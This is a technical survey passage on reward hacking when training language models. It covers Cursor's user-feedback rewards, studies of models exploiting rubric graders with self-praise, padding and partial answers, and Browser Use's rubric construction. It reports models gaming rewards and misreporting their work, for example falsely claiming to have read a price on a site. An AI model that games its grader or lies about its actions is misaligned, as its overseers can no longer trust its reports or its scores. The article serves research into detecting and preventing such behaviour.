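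That last point is true but doesn't help much, because a reward that captured everything users want couldn't be hacked. In both of Cursor's cases, the model exploited something the reward left out. Broken calls and needless questions presumably annoyed users, but the training data excluded the broken calls, and the edit-based part of the reward didn't penalise questions.

User reactions can still help if Cursor measures them separately from the reward. A version that broke tool calls on hard tasks would probably draw more complaints in an A/B test, and a drop in the editing rate would reveal one that stopped editing. Cursor found the needless questions through monitoring. A simulation has no real users to react, so engineers would have to find the same problem by reading attempts or building further tests.

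This protection is strongest for failures that users notice quickly, such as code that crashes on the first run, and much weaker for hidden faults. Suppose a developer could write a login form in two ways, one of which lets an attacker read the database. Both work when the developer tries them. If the unsafe version is shorter and users keep it 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the safe one, the unsafe version earns a higher reward on average. The attack might come months after Cursor calculated that reward.

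A/B tests wouldn't reveal this either, because the unsafe version would look slightly better. The usual defence of noisy feedback is that its errors affect both versions alike, but they don't if one version's mistakes are harder to see. Security tests before each release might catch the problem if they covered this type of fault.

Users also seem to be checking agents' changes less. Hyrax (2026) reports from Cursor's data that the share of agent-generated changes reaching commits (saved sets of changes) without a separate step in which the developer accepted them rose from 7% on January 1, 2026 to 36.3% by May 16. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* interprets this as developers no longer personally checking the code, but the figures don't establish that, because a developer or colleague may still review the commit later. In a survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, only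 48% of developers said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it, although 96% didn't fully trust it to work correctly.

Pull requests, the sets of changes submitted for review, are also getting larger. Their median size has more than doubled since the first week of January, according to Cursor's usage index. Larger changes take longer to review, so a kept edit may be weaker evidence of quality now than when Cursor began using the signal. The Keep Rate could even rise just because people read less of what they keep.

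### Longer tasks and slower feedback

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening its training cycle for stability while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

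If Cursor kept the short cycle, feedback on longer tasks would often arrive too late for the next update. Suppose Cursor collects data for four hours before each update, and users start tasks at a steady rate. If feedback arrives an hour after a task starts, 75% of the tasks can be counted. If it arrives after three hours, only 25% can. Discarding the rest would train Composer mostly on short tasks, and failing attempts that ran past the deadline would go unpenalized. Saving unfinished tasks for a later update would avoid this, but their data would then come from an older version of the model. Cursor hasn't said how it handles unfinished tasks.

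Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which decision caused the result. A single attempt can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Cursor's May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 describes the final reward as a noisy signal of where something went wrong. For that model, Cursor added a method similar to the self-distillation described earlier, but with a hint in place of the user's reply. For example, if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. But the method depends on knowing which decision was wrong, and a user who rejects three hours of work may not know which one it was.

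The most recent detailed account of Cursor's feedback system is Robinson's talk from mid-2026. He describes an outer loop in which Cursor collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments, reports from its own engineers and A/B test results. Cursor uses these to write better tests and harder training tasks, and an inner loop then trains the model on those tasks. In his account, user feedback influences what Cursor trains for but isn't necessarily the reward itself. A kept edit with a hidden bug does less damage in such a system because the reward comes from a test or another grader. Robinson doesn't say whether the five-hour loop is still running, and Plushcap's *Cursor Blog* lists no Cursor post from late April to the end of October 2026 with a title that mentions it.

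## How rubric rewards fail under training

Users may keep an edit that contains a security hole they never notice, so rewarding kept edits can't teach a model to avoid that hole. A rubric can, if its author thinks of the fault and the grader checks for it correctly. Much of the research on these two conditions comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Its researchers published an influential method for training on rubrics in July 2025 and a detailed study of how such training goes wrong in May 2026.

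### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Their method works like this:

1. A stronger model reads a prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones.
2. The same model labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
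3. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, and a cheap model grader, GPT-4o-mini, marks them against the rubric.

The researchers tried two ways to turn the marks into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, a program calculates the weighted share of the criteria that the grader marked as met. In *implicit aggregation*, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10.

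Implicit aggregation worked best overall. On HealthBench, which contains 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the trained policy scored up to 31% higher than one trained on 1–10 ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard multiple-choice science questions, its advantage was 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the 31% may reflect what that grader accepts. The GPQA result is more reliable because those questions have an answer key.

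Rubrics worked better when they were written with a reference answer. In a further experiment on HealthBench prompts, policies trained with these rubrics scored 35.9%, about the same as those trained with human-written rubrics (34.8%). Policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0%, and those trained on plain ratings, with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, scored 23.9%.

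### How one false credit changes the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for explicit aggregation that also covers undesirable properties, which have negative weights:

R = [Σ<sup>+</sup> w<sub>k</sub> g<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sup>−</sup> |w<sub>k</sub>| (1 − g<sub>k</sub>)] / Σ |w<sub>k</sub>|

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k*, and g<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the grader decides the criterion is true of the response and 0 otherwise. Σ<sup>+</sup> is the sum over criteria with positive weights, Σ<sup>−</sup> is the sum over those with negative weights, and the last Σ is the sum over all criteria. A response therefore earns points for having good properties and for avoiding bad ones.

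Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The response warns about bleeding and recommends paracetamol, but doesn't explain why paracetamol is safer. A careful grader notices the missing explanation and a lenient one doesn't:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | met, 5 points | met, 5 points |
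| Names a safer painkiller and explains why it is safer | 3 | not met, 0 points | met, 3 points |
| Tells the user to stop taking the blood thinner | −2 | not true, 2 points | not true, 2 points |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

An error of 0.3 can matter as much in training as an error of 1, because computing the advantage involves dividing by the spread of rewards within the group. If four otherwise equally good responses all lack the explanation and the grader overlooks this in only one, that response gets the same advantage as a single pass among three failures, so a small grading error decides which response the policy learns from.

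### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy gains reward from such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts. The grader was either GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* also used, or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded a sample of responses against the same rubrics.

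Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. A new credit that only two judges reject doesn't count, so the measure is cautious.

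| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judges before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| False credits before training, as a share of all marks | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

A grader that agrees with the judges 83% of the time can still give many false credits when a policy meets few of the criteria, and the untrained policy met only a minority of them. Suppose a response meets 30 of 100 criteria, and the grader misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 others. Then 10 of the grader's 33 credits, or about 30%, are false even before training.

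The exploitation rate could also rise only because the policy runs out of real improvements, so that most of the new credits are errors. But in medicine, the quality of the responses eventually fell. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward calculated from the judges' marks rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, this policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation when trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

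The judges are also models and may miss some of the same problems as the training graders, though on a separate set of responses they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts typically agree with each other. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

### What graders wrongly accept

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. One of their rubrics requires a statement that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Here is how a grader might wrongly credit three invented responses:

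- **Partial compound (36.0% of cases).** The response says that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass but doesn't mention dilution. The grader accepts half of a two-part requirement.
- **Implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The response says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless. The grader infers that the writer knows about dilution and credits a statement that isn't there.
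- **Imprecise verification (29.4%).** The response says that pregnancy affects the blood. The grader accepts the right topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total. Those shares also stayed stable throughout training, so the policy produced more errors of the same types rather than producing new ones.

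In other experiments, policies learned cruder methods, such as asserting that their own answers were correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that first learned to imitate responses written to satisfy a rubric and then trained on rubric rewards for science questions. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its responses contained statements such as claims that they were correct or met the requirements. When the researchers told the same grader not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, whose initial training was based on its own responses, rarely made such claims, and its score barely changed.

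### Which biases a policy finds

It is hard to trace this kind of behaviour to a particular bias in an ordinary grader, which has many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grader's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

In these terms, reward hacking raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls. As in Meta's rankings, a bias has an effect only if it favours some responses to a prompt over others.

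Since nobody can observe true quality directly, the researchers used an ordinary model grader's score as a stand-in and added a known bias. A second grader gave a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature (certain words, a certain layout, a blessing or self-praise). A response with a base score of 0.4 that included self-praise would then score 0.9 and outrank a response scoring 0.6 without self-praise.

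Qwen3-4B was trained with each of the four biases on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the bias rewarded features already common in good responses. In the health data, blessings were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the policy began to exploit that bias at step 68. Self-praise was much more common in bad responses, and the policy began to exploit that bias only at step 460.

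Self-praise did harm despite its late start. The self-praising health model scored 36.1% on HealthBench, down from 42.8% before training, while a model trained without the added bias scored 47.4%. Some other hacked models lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on a model grader, so a developer who checked only a general benchmark could miss the problem.

### What the rubric leaves out

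Even a perfect grader using the ibuprofen rubric would give full marks to a response that met all three criteria but also made a false claim about dosage.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem, *rubric omission*, from grader error by having the reference judges compare responses with and without the rubric. For 500 prompts, the judges chose between a response from the original model and one from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same models judged both times, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

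The judges who worked without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add. During training, average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses also made more wrong claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were wrong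 was almost unrelated to how many of the content criteria a response met.

The judges without the rubric still had general instructions that were unfavourable to long responses. They were told to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The 78.4% may therefore overstate how much an ordinary reader would prefer the original. These instructions don't explain the fall in factual correctness as easily.

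The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Among prompts without ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model 57% of the time. This fits the explanation that missing penalties cause the reversal, although other differences between the two sets of prompts could contribute.

### When easy points replace the important one

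A criterion can be in the rubric and still have too little influence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose ten criteria have equal weight and one is to tell the user to call an ambulance. A response that omits this but meets the other nine scores 0.9. A response that includes it but meets only four of the others scores 0.5.

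After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on for judging whether a response handles the situation appropriately fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the advice to see a doctor.

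Editing the untrained model's answers showed what the reward would encourage. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. A policy could therefore increase its reward by naming such an item, even if it dropped the main advice.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the ambulance example, suppose the ambulance criterion belongs to a group of four and the other six criteria form two groups of three. The score of the response that omits the ambulance falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the other response meets all four criteria in the ambulance group and one other criterion, its score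 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The gap narrows, but the worse response still scores higher because it earns full credit for the other two groups.

ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The score on the detailed criteria reached 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Having the grader give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, which may be one reason implicit aggregation did well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

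Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found the same kind of trade-off in chat. As the total rubric score rose, scores on criteria about conciseness steadily fell. These criteria carried little weight, so the policy could gain more by adding content than it lost by being wordy. Adding a criterion against a fault may therefore do little unless its weight is large enough to offset the points the fault helps to earn.

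### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of prompts is expensive, so models usually write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests what happens when the available evidence can't answer the question. The benchmark has 169 such tasks and 48 similar but answerable ones. Each impossible task comes with a *certificate*, a list of what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

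In one task, the user demanded a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The supplied documents contained no prevention trials, so no honest percentage was possible. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. A response giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while one that honestly explained that the documents couldn't support any figure scored 36.

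Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if an attacking model could write an answer that violated the certificate and still scored at least as high as an honest one. On 150 tasks, 8% to 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 tasks chosen because they had already defeated other rubric writers, 36% to 98% were exploited. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on those 45 tasks, so someone who knows what the evidence supports can grade them safely.

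Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. The share of hard tasks with exploitable rubrics fell from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for a second, and from 67% to 49% for a third.

The exploitation rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers for certificate violations. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with the original checker and 67% and 76% with two replacements. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training normally sees only its rewards, so the rates measure how many rubrics a capable attacker can exploit rather than how many a policy would learn to exploit.

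### Stronger graders

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader greatly reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Overall quality, as rated by judges without the rubric, also fell less. On the seven-point scale, it fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. A stronger grader applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

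Cost is the other obstacle, because training needs a grade for every response. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that the stronger grader they used for periodic checks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Combining graders can also help, depending on the method. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with five different graders and found that the choice of grader alone substantially changed the results. Averaging several graders' scores did no better than using the best grader. Giving more weight to confident graders and leaving out responses on which they strongly disagreed beat every individual grader on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. However, leaving responses out means that a bad response escapes a penalty if it divides the graders, a risk Cursor discovered with broken tool calls.

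### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer can limit the damage by stopping there. The training reward doesn't reveal the peak, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the policy the rubric, let it write a response *o*, and then compare how likely the policy is to write *o* with and without the rubric:

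Δ = average of [log π(*o* | prompt) − log π(*o* | prompt, rubric)]

The average is per token. If a token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 25% without it, it contributes −0.69. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 40%, the token contributes −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to do on its own what it would do with the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reward based on the reference judges' marks (the reference reward), with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing around the middle of training, near the peak of the reference reward. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the highest training reward.

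The signal measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, so it doesn't detect what the rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Reading the training logs can catch some of what this misses. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses to find habits that become more common. In the six hacked runs, its best version placed the start of hacking within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six. Each run had only one artificial bias, so a mixture of subtler ones would probably be harder to find.

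### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* makes shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, a program removes a random subset of the criteria before calculating the reward. All responses to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the "well-organised" criterion gets credit for it only some of the time.

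Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its responses to separate test prompts every 20 steps. These are the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
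| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points with none dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a much better science model (67.5%) than continuing to train with dropout (57.4%). Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

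Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and doing so improved the results further.

Xia and colleagues tested dropout independently with Qwen3-4B. Compared with the plain rubric reward, dropout raised late-training scores on four benchmarks by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and their own method raised them by 1.9 to 9.0 points. Their method groups criteria by type, such as factual reliability or communication style, compares the responses within each type, and gives every type equal influence. A type with many criteria therefore can't outweigh one with few, but the method can't help with a type that the rubric omits.

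### Attacking the rubric before training

Omissions have to be fixed in the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate model confirms the defect, another revises the rubric so the response no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

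In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer is Paris. An attacking response gives Paris as the capital but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric adds a check for the false location.

On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs hardly changed the number of criteria. When the model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response, the 77.1% figure fell to 71.7%.

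The researchers then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries from WildChat. RubricArmor's repaired rubrics produced the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the gains over one-attempt rubrics were sometimes small. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4% with the repaired rubrics, 41.7% with the one-attempt rubrics and 40.0% before training. The researchers didn't track whether quality fell late in training while the reward kept rising, so the evidence that RubricArmor prevents reward hacking is indirect. RubricArmor also depends on a model detecting the defects in a rubric, and a mistaken repair could penalise good responses.

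### From curated prompts to production requests

Nearly all of these studies are controlled experiments on curated prompts, with small open models as policies and other models judging quality. A 65% exploitation rate for a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions is therefore not an estimate of how often a commercial assistant exploits its grader. The effect of rubric training also varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, preferred the trained one in writing and everyday dialogue, and disagreed with each other in science.

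False credits, easy points and unlisted faults can probably affect any request graded with a rubric, because they come from the way rubric rewards work rather than from medical prompts. Omission may well be a bigger problem for production requests, which rarely come with a reference answer to guide the rubric writer. The relevant result from Gunjal and colleagues' experiment is therefore the 32.0% for rubrics written without references, which was still well above the 23.9% for ratings without a rubric. Users also ask questions that the files they supply can't answer, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a model may then write a rubric that rewards a confident guess.

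Developers who build rubrics from production traffic, as Browser Use does, can run Mahmoud and colleagues' two comparisons on their own policy. They need a stronger grader and a sample of the latest responses. The original study used only 300 prompts for each check of the exploitation rate. If the stronger grader rejects many of the credits that the training grader gave, the training grader needs to be replaced or corrected. If the stronger grader accepts the credits but picks the older model's responses over the latest ones when it isn't given the rubric, the criteria or their weights need to change.

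## How Browser Use builds rubrics from production browsing tasks

Browser Use makes software that lets a language model operate a web browser. The company turns some of its users' requests, such as collecting listings from a site, into training and test tasks, each with its own rubric. Users rarely supply the right answer, and the websites keep changing, so the company has to establish the facts before a grader can check anything. Yue's post *How we Made Scalable Long-Horizon RL Environments for Browser Use* is the company's own account of how it does this, and accompanies a public sample of 200 tasks.

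### From user traffic to usable tasks

The process starts with several hundred million submissions. Merging similar ones leaves about ten million distinct tasks, and a series of filters then removes most of these:

| Stage | Share kept | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic exclusions | not published | Requests involving local files or networks, text not clearly in English, very short or very long requests, known benchmark questions |
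| Sampling | about 1% | Tasks left out at random or to save cost |
| Suitability filter | about 13% | Requests that are too easy, too vague or impossible, or that would change something on a live site |
| Personal data | about 93% | Requests that identify someone or can't work without private details |
| Difficulty screen | just over 40% | Requests that a modest model completes too easily, or that no model can complete |

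About one in twenty sampled tasks passes the last three stages.

The suitability filter reads only the text of the request. Browser Use's staff labelled 900 tasks by hand and recorded a reason for each label. An agent built on Claude Fable 5 then wrote 21 versions of a prompt for getting a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to reproduce those labels. With the final version, the model's labels matched the staff's on 77% of tasks, and on 81% of a sample the company had set aside for a final test. Larger models cost about five times as much and rejected too many suitable tasks.

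This filter makes the tasks less representative of what users ask for. It excludes purchases and form submissions because an agent can't, for example, buy the same plane ticket on every training attempt. Mistakes on these requests could do the user serious harm. The filter also rejects requests that are too vague for any grader to judge, which are the ones that make production traffic so hard to grade.

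Browser Use keeps a task that contains personal details if it would still work with an invented name, email address and phone number. A program replaces the real details with those of a standard fictional person. Of the suitable tasks, 4.4% needed this substitution and 88.4% needed no change. The company discarded 3.3% and held 3.9% for review.

A request can look reasonable but be impossible, most often because it is out of date, so the difficulty screen has to run the task. MiniMax M3, a fairly cheap model, attempts each task up to eight times, stopping after three or six attempts if the result is already clear. Tasks it never completes go to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. In one batch, Opus completed about a third of them, so that third was hard but possible.

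### Why revising a rubric after each attempt failed

The screen needs scores before anyone has written a finished rubric. Browser Use therefore starts each task with a nearly empty file that only the grader can see. After every attempt, the grader scores the trace and updates the file with what it has learned, such as the correct answer, routes that work and false claims that agents tend to make. It then uses the revised file to judge the next attempt.

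This is good enough to separate tasks that every attempt completes from tasks that none completes. But the file didn't settle into an accurate rubric as attempts accumulated. On hard tasks, 59% of judgements still changed the rubric in the ninth wave of attempts.

According to Yue, this happened because each judge saw only one trace and couldn't visit the website. In his example, an agent confidently but wrongly reports that a page has seven listings. The judge has no reason to doubt this and may record it as a fact. If the page has nine listings, the next agent to count them correctly loses credit. A later judge may change the number to nine, and another may change it back after the next miscount. More attempts produce more claims, but the judge still has no way to choose between them.

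If the file served as a training reward while it contained the wrong number, it would favour agents that miscount in the same way.

### Eighteen attempts and a check on the live site

For the tasks it selects, Browser Use now collects all the attempts before writing the final rubric. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, each try the task twice. A single agent built on Claude Fable 5 then works as follows:

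1. It searches the eighteen traces, using the problems that earlier judges reported as leads.
2. It opens the trace behind each reported problem and decides whether the problem is real. It doesn't reuse any earlier score.
3. It visits the website in a live browser and checks every fact it plans to rely on.
4. It writes the rubric and records the date on which it checked each fact.

Because the agent has all the traces, it can see when one reports seven listings and another reports nine, and it can check the website for the correct number. It separately marks claims that something appears nowhere on a site, because failing to find something doesn't prove that it isn't there.

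The dates matter because a price that was correct when recorded may be wrong three months later. Browser Use removes tasks that depend on future events or on data that changes faster than its release cycle, but it keeps some that use live market data. Yue doesn't say how often the company rechecks the recorded facts.

Comparing attempts can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. If capable agents pursue different goals, no rubric can be right for all of them. The company can then clarify what counts as finished, without hinting at how to do the task, and collect new attempts. It also rewrites the tasks in a more uniform style, so the published requests aren't in users' exact words.

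### From findings to a score

Each item in the rubric checks one thing. The grader marks it as met, violated or not applicable, and cites the step in the trace that supports the finding. A program adds the weights of the met items. The weights total 100 and none is negative, which makes the scoring simpler than the formula Mahmoud and colleagues used.

Suppose a user asks for a table of the annual prices of a museum's three memberships. In this invented example, the rubric-writing agent checked the museum's website on October 12 and found prices of £45, £80 and £250. One attempt might receive these findings:

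| Item | Weight | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives £45 for individual membership | 20 | Met, step 6 | 20 |
| Gives £80 for family membership | 20 | Met, step 8 | 20 |
| Gives £250 for patron membership | 30 | Violated, step 11: took £200 from an old press release | 0 |
| Puts the prices in a table | 30 | Met, step 14 | 30 |
| **Score** | **100** | | **70** |

A reader who disputes the score can open step 11 and the museum's price page to see which finding is wrong. That is much harder if a model gives the whole attempt a single score of 70.

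The grader also reports whether the agent lied, fabricated something or hacked the reward. If so, the program replaces the score with zero. Suppose the agent can't open the page with the patron price but remembers £250 from its training data. If it admits that it couldn't check, it loses the points for that item and scores 70. If it claims to have read the price on the site, it scores zero if the grader catches the lie and 100 if the grader misses it.

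Without the zero rule, a detected lie would also score 70, so lying would never score worse than honesty. With the rule, the expected score for lying is 100(1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance of detection. This exceeds the honest score of 70 only if *d* is below 30%. The rule deters lying least on tasks where the agent does worst. If an honest attempt would earn just 10 points, the grader has to detect more than 90% of lies to make honesty the better policy.

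Wrongly accusing an agent of inventing a claim is also a serious error, because the agent loses every point it earned. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, by Browser Use's chief technology officer, Zunic, describes how a judge can make this mistake. Screenshots and page text take up a lot of space, so software may cut part of the record before the judge sees it. If the missing part contained the evidence for a true claim, the claim looks invented.

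### Grading the same attempt again

Browser Use tests its rubrics by grading *frozen traces*, which are saved records of an agent's attempts. If a rubric item changes from met to violated when the grader scores the same trace again, a change in the agent's behaviour can't be the cause.

Most items never flipped. When the company examined those that did, it usually found that two runs of the same grader had read the wording differently. For example, "Gives the price of each membership" leaves it unclear whether a monthly price is acceptable. The rubric-writing agent receives the conflicting findings side by side and rewrites the item as a more precise rule, such as "gives the price for twelve months". It can do this up to three times.

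One round of rewriting reduced flips by a third, and two rounds reduced them by 84%. The share of tasks that needed more work fell from 25% to 7% and then to zero. In the final selection, Browser Use removed 10% of the tasks with rubrics for faults in the rubric and another 10% for faults in the measurement. The rubric items in the remaining tasks flip less than 1% of the time.

That rate is low, but if a rubric has ten items and each independently has a 1% chance of flipping, at least one will flip in about 10% of regradings. The rate also excludes tasks whose items kept flipping after three rewrites, so it doesn't show how consistently the method grades production requests in general.

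Changing the grading model can have a much larger effect. In an experiment by Zunic, eleven judge models graded the same 104 finished attempts. The strictest passed 62.5% and the most lenient 83.7%, and the judges disagreed about 47 of the attempts. Yue's test repeats the same grader, so it doesn't show whether a different model would interpret the new rubrics the same way.

Browser Use has changed its view of what a judge should produce. In *Browser Agent Benchmark*, Yue (2026) preferred true/false verdicts to rubric scores for the company's January 2026 benchmark because models tended to give middling scores to both successes and failures. Zunic later found that results were less stable when read as pass/fail. Across four runs of one judge on the same traces, the pass rate varied by 20 percentage points, while the average score on a 0–100 scale varied by half a point. The newer rubrics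 partly reconcile these findings because the grader makes a simple decision about each item and the program still produces a score with partial credit.

### A stable rubric can still be wrong

If the rubric-writing agent had found the old press release and recorded £200 as the patron price, every grader would accept £200 and reject the correct £250. The verdict on that item would never change between gradings, so the regrading test would not send it back for revision. Training on it would teach agents to trust old press releases.

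Rewriting a rubric item can also make judges agree without establishing what the user wanted. One real task asked the agent to open a recommended "space" on a website and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent used another public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed this attempt and six failed it. Either a rule that any public space counts or a rule that only recommended spaces count would end the disagreement, but regrading can't show which rule the user would have chosen.

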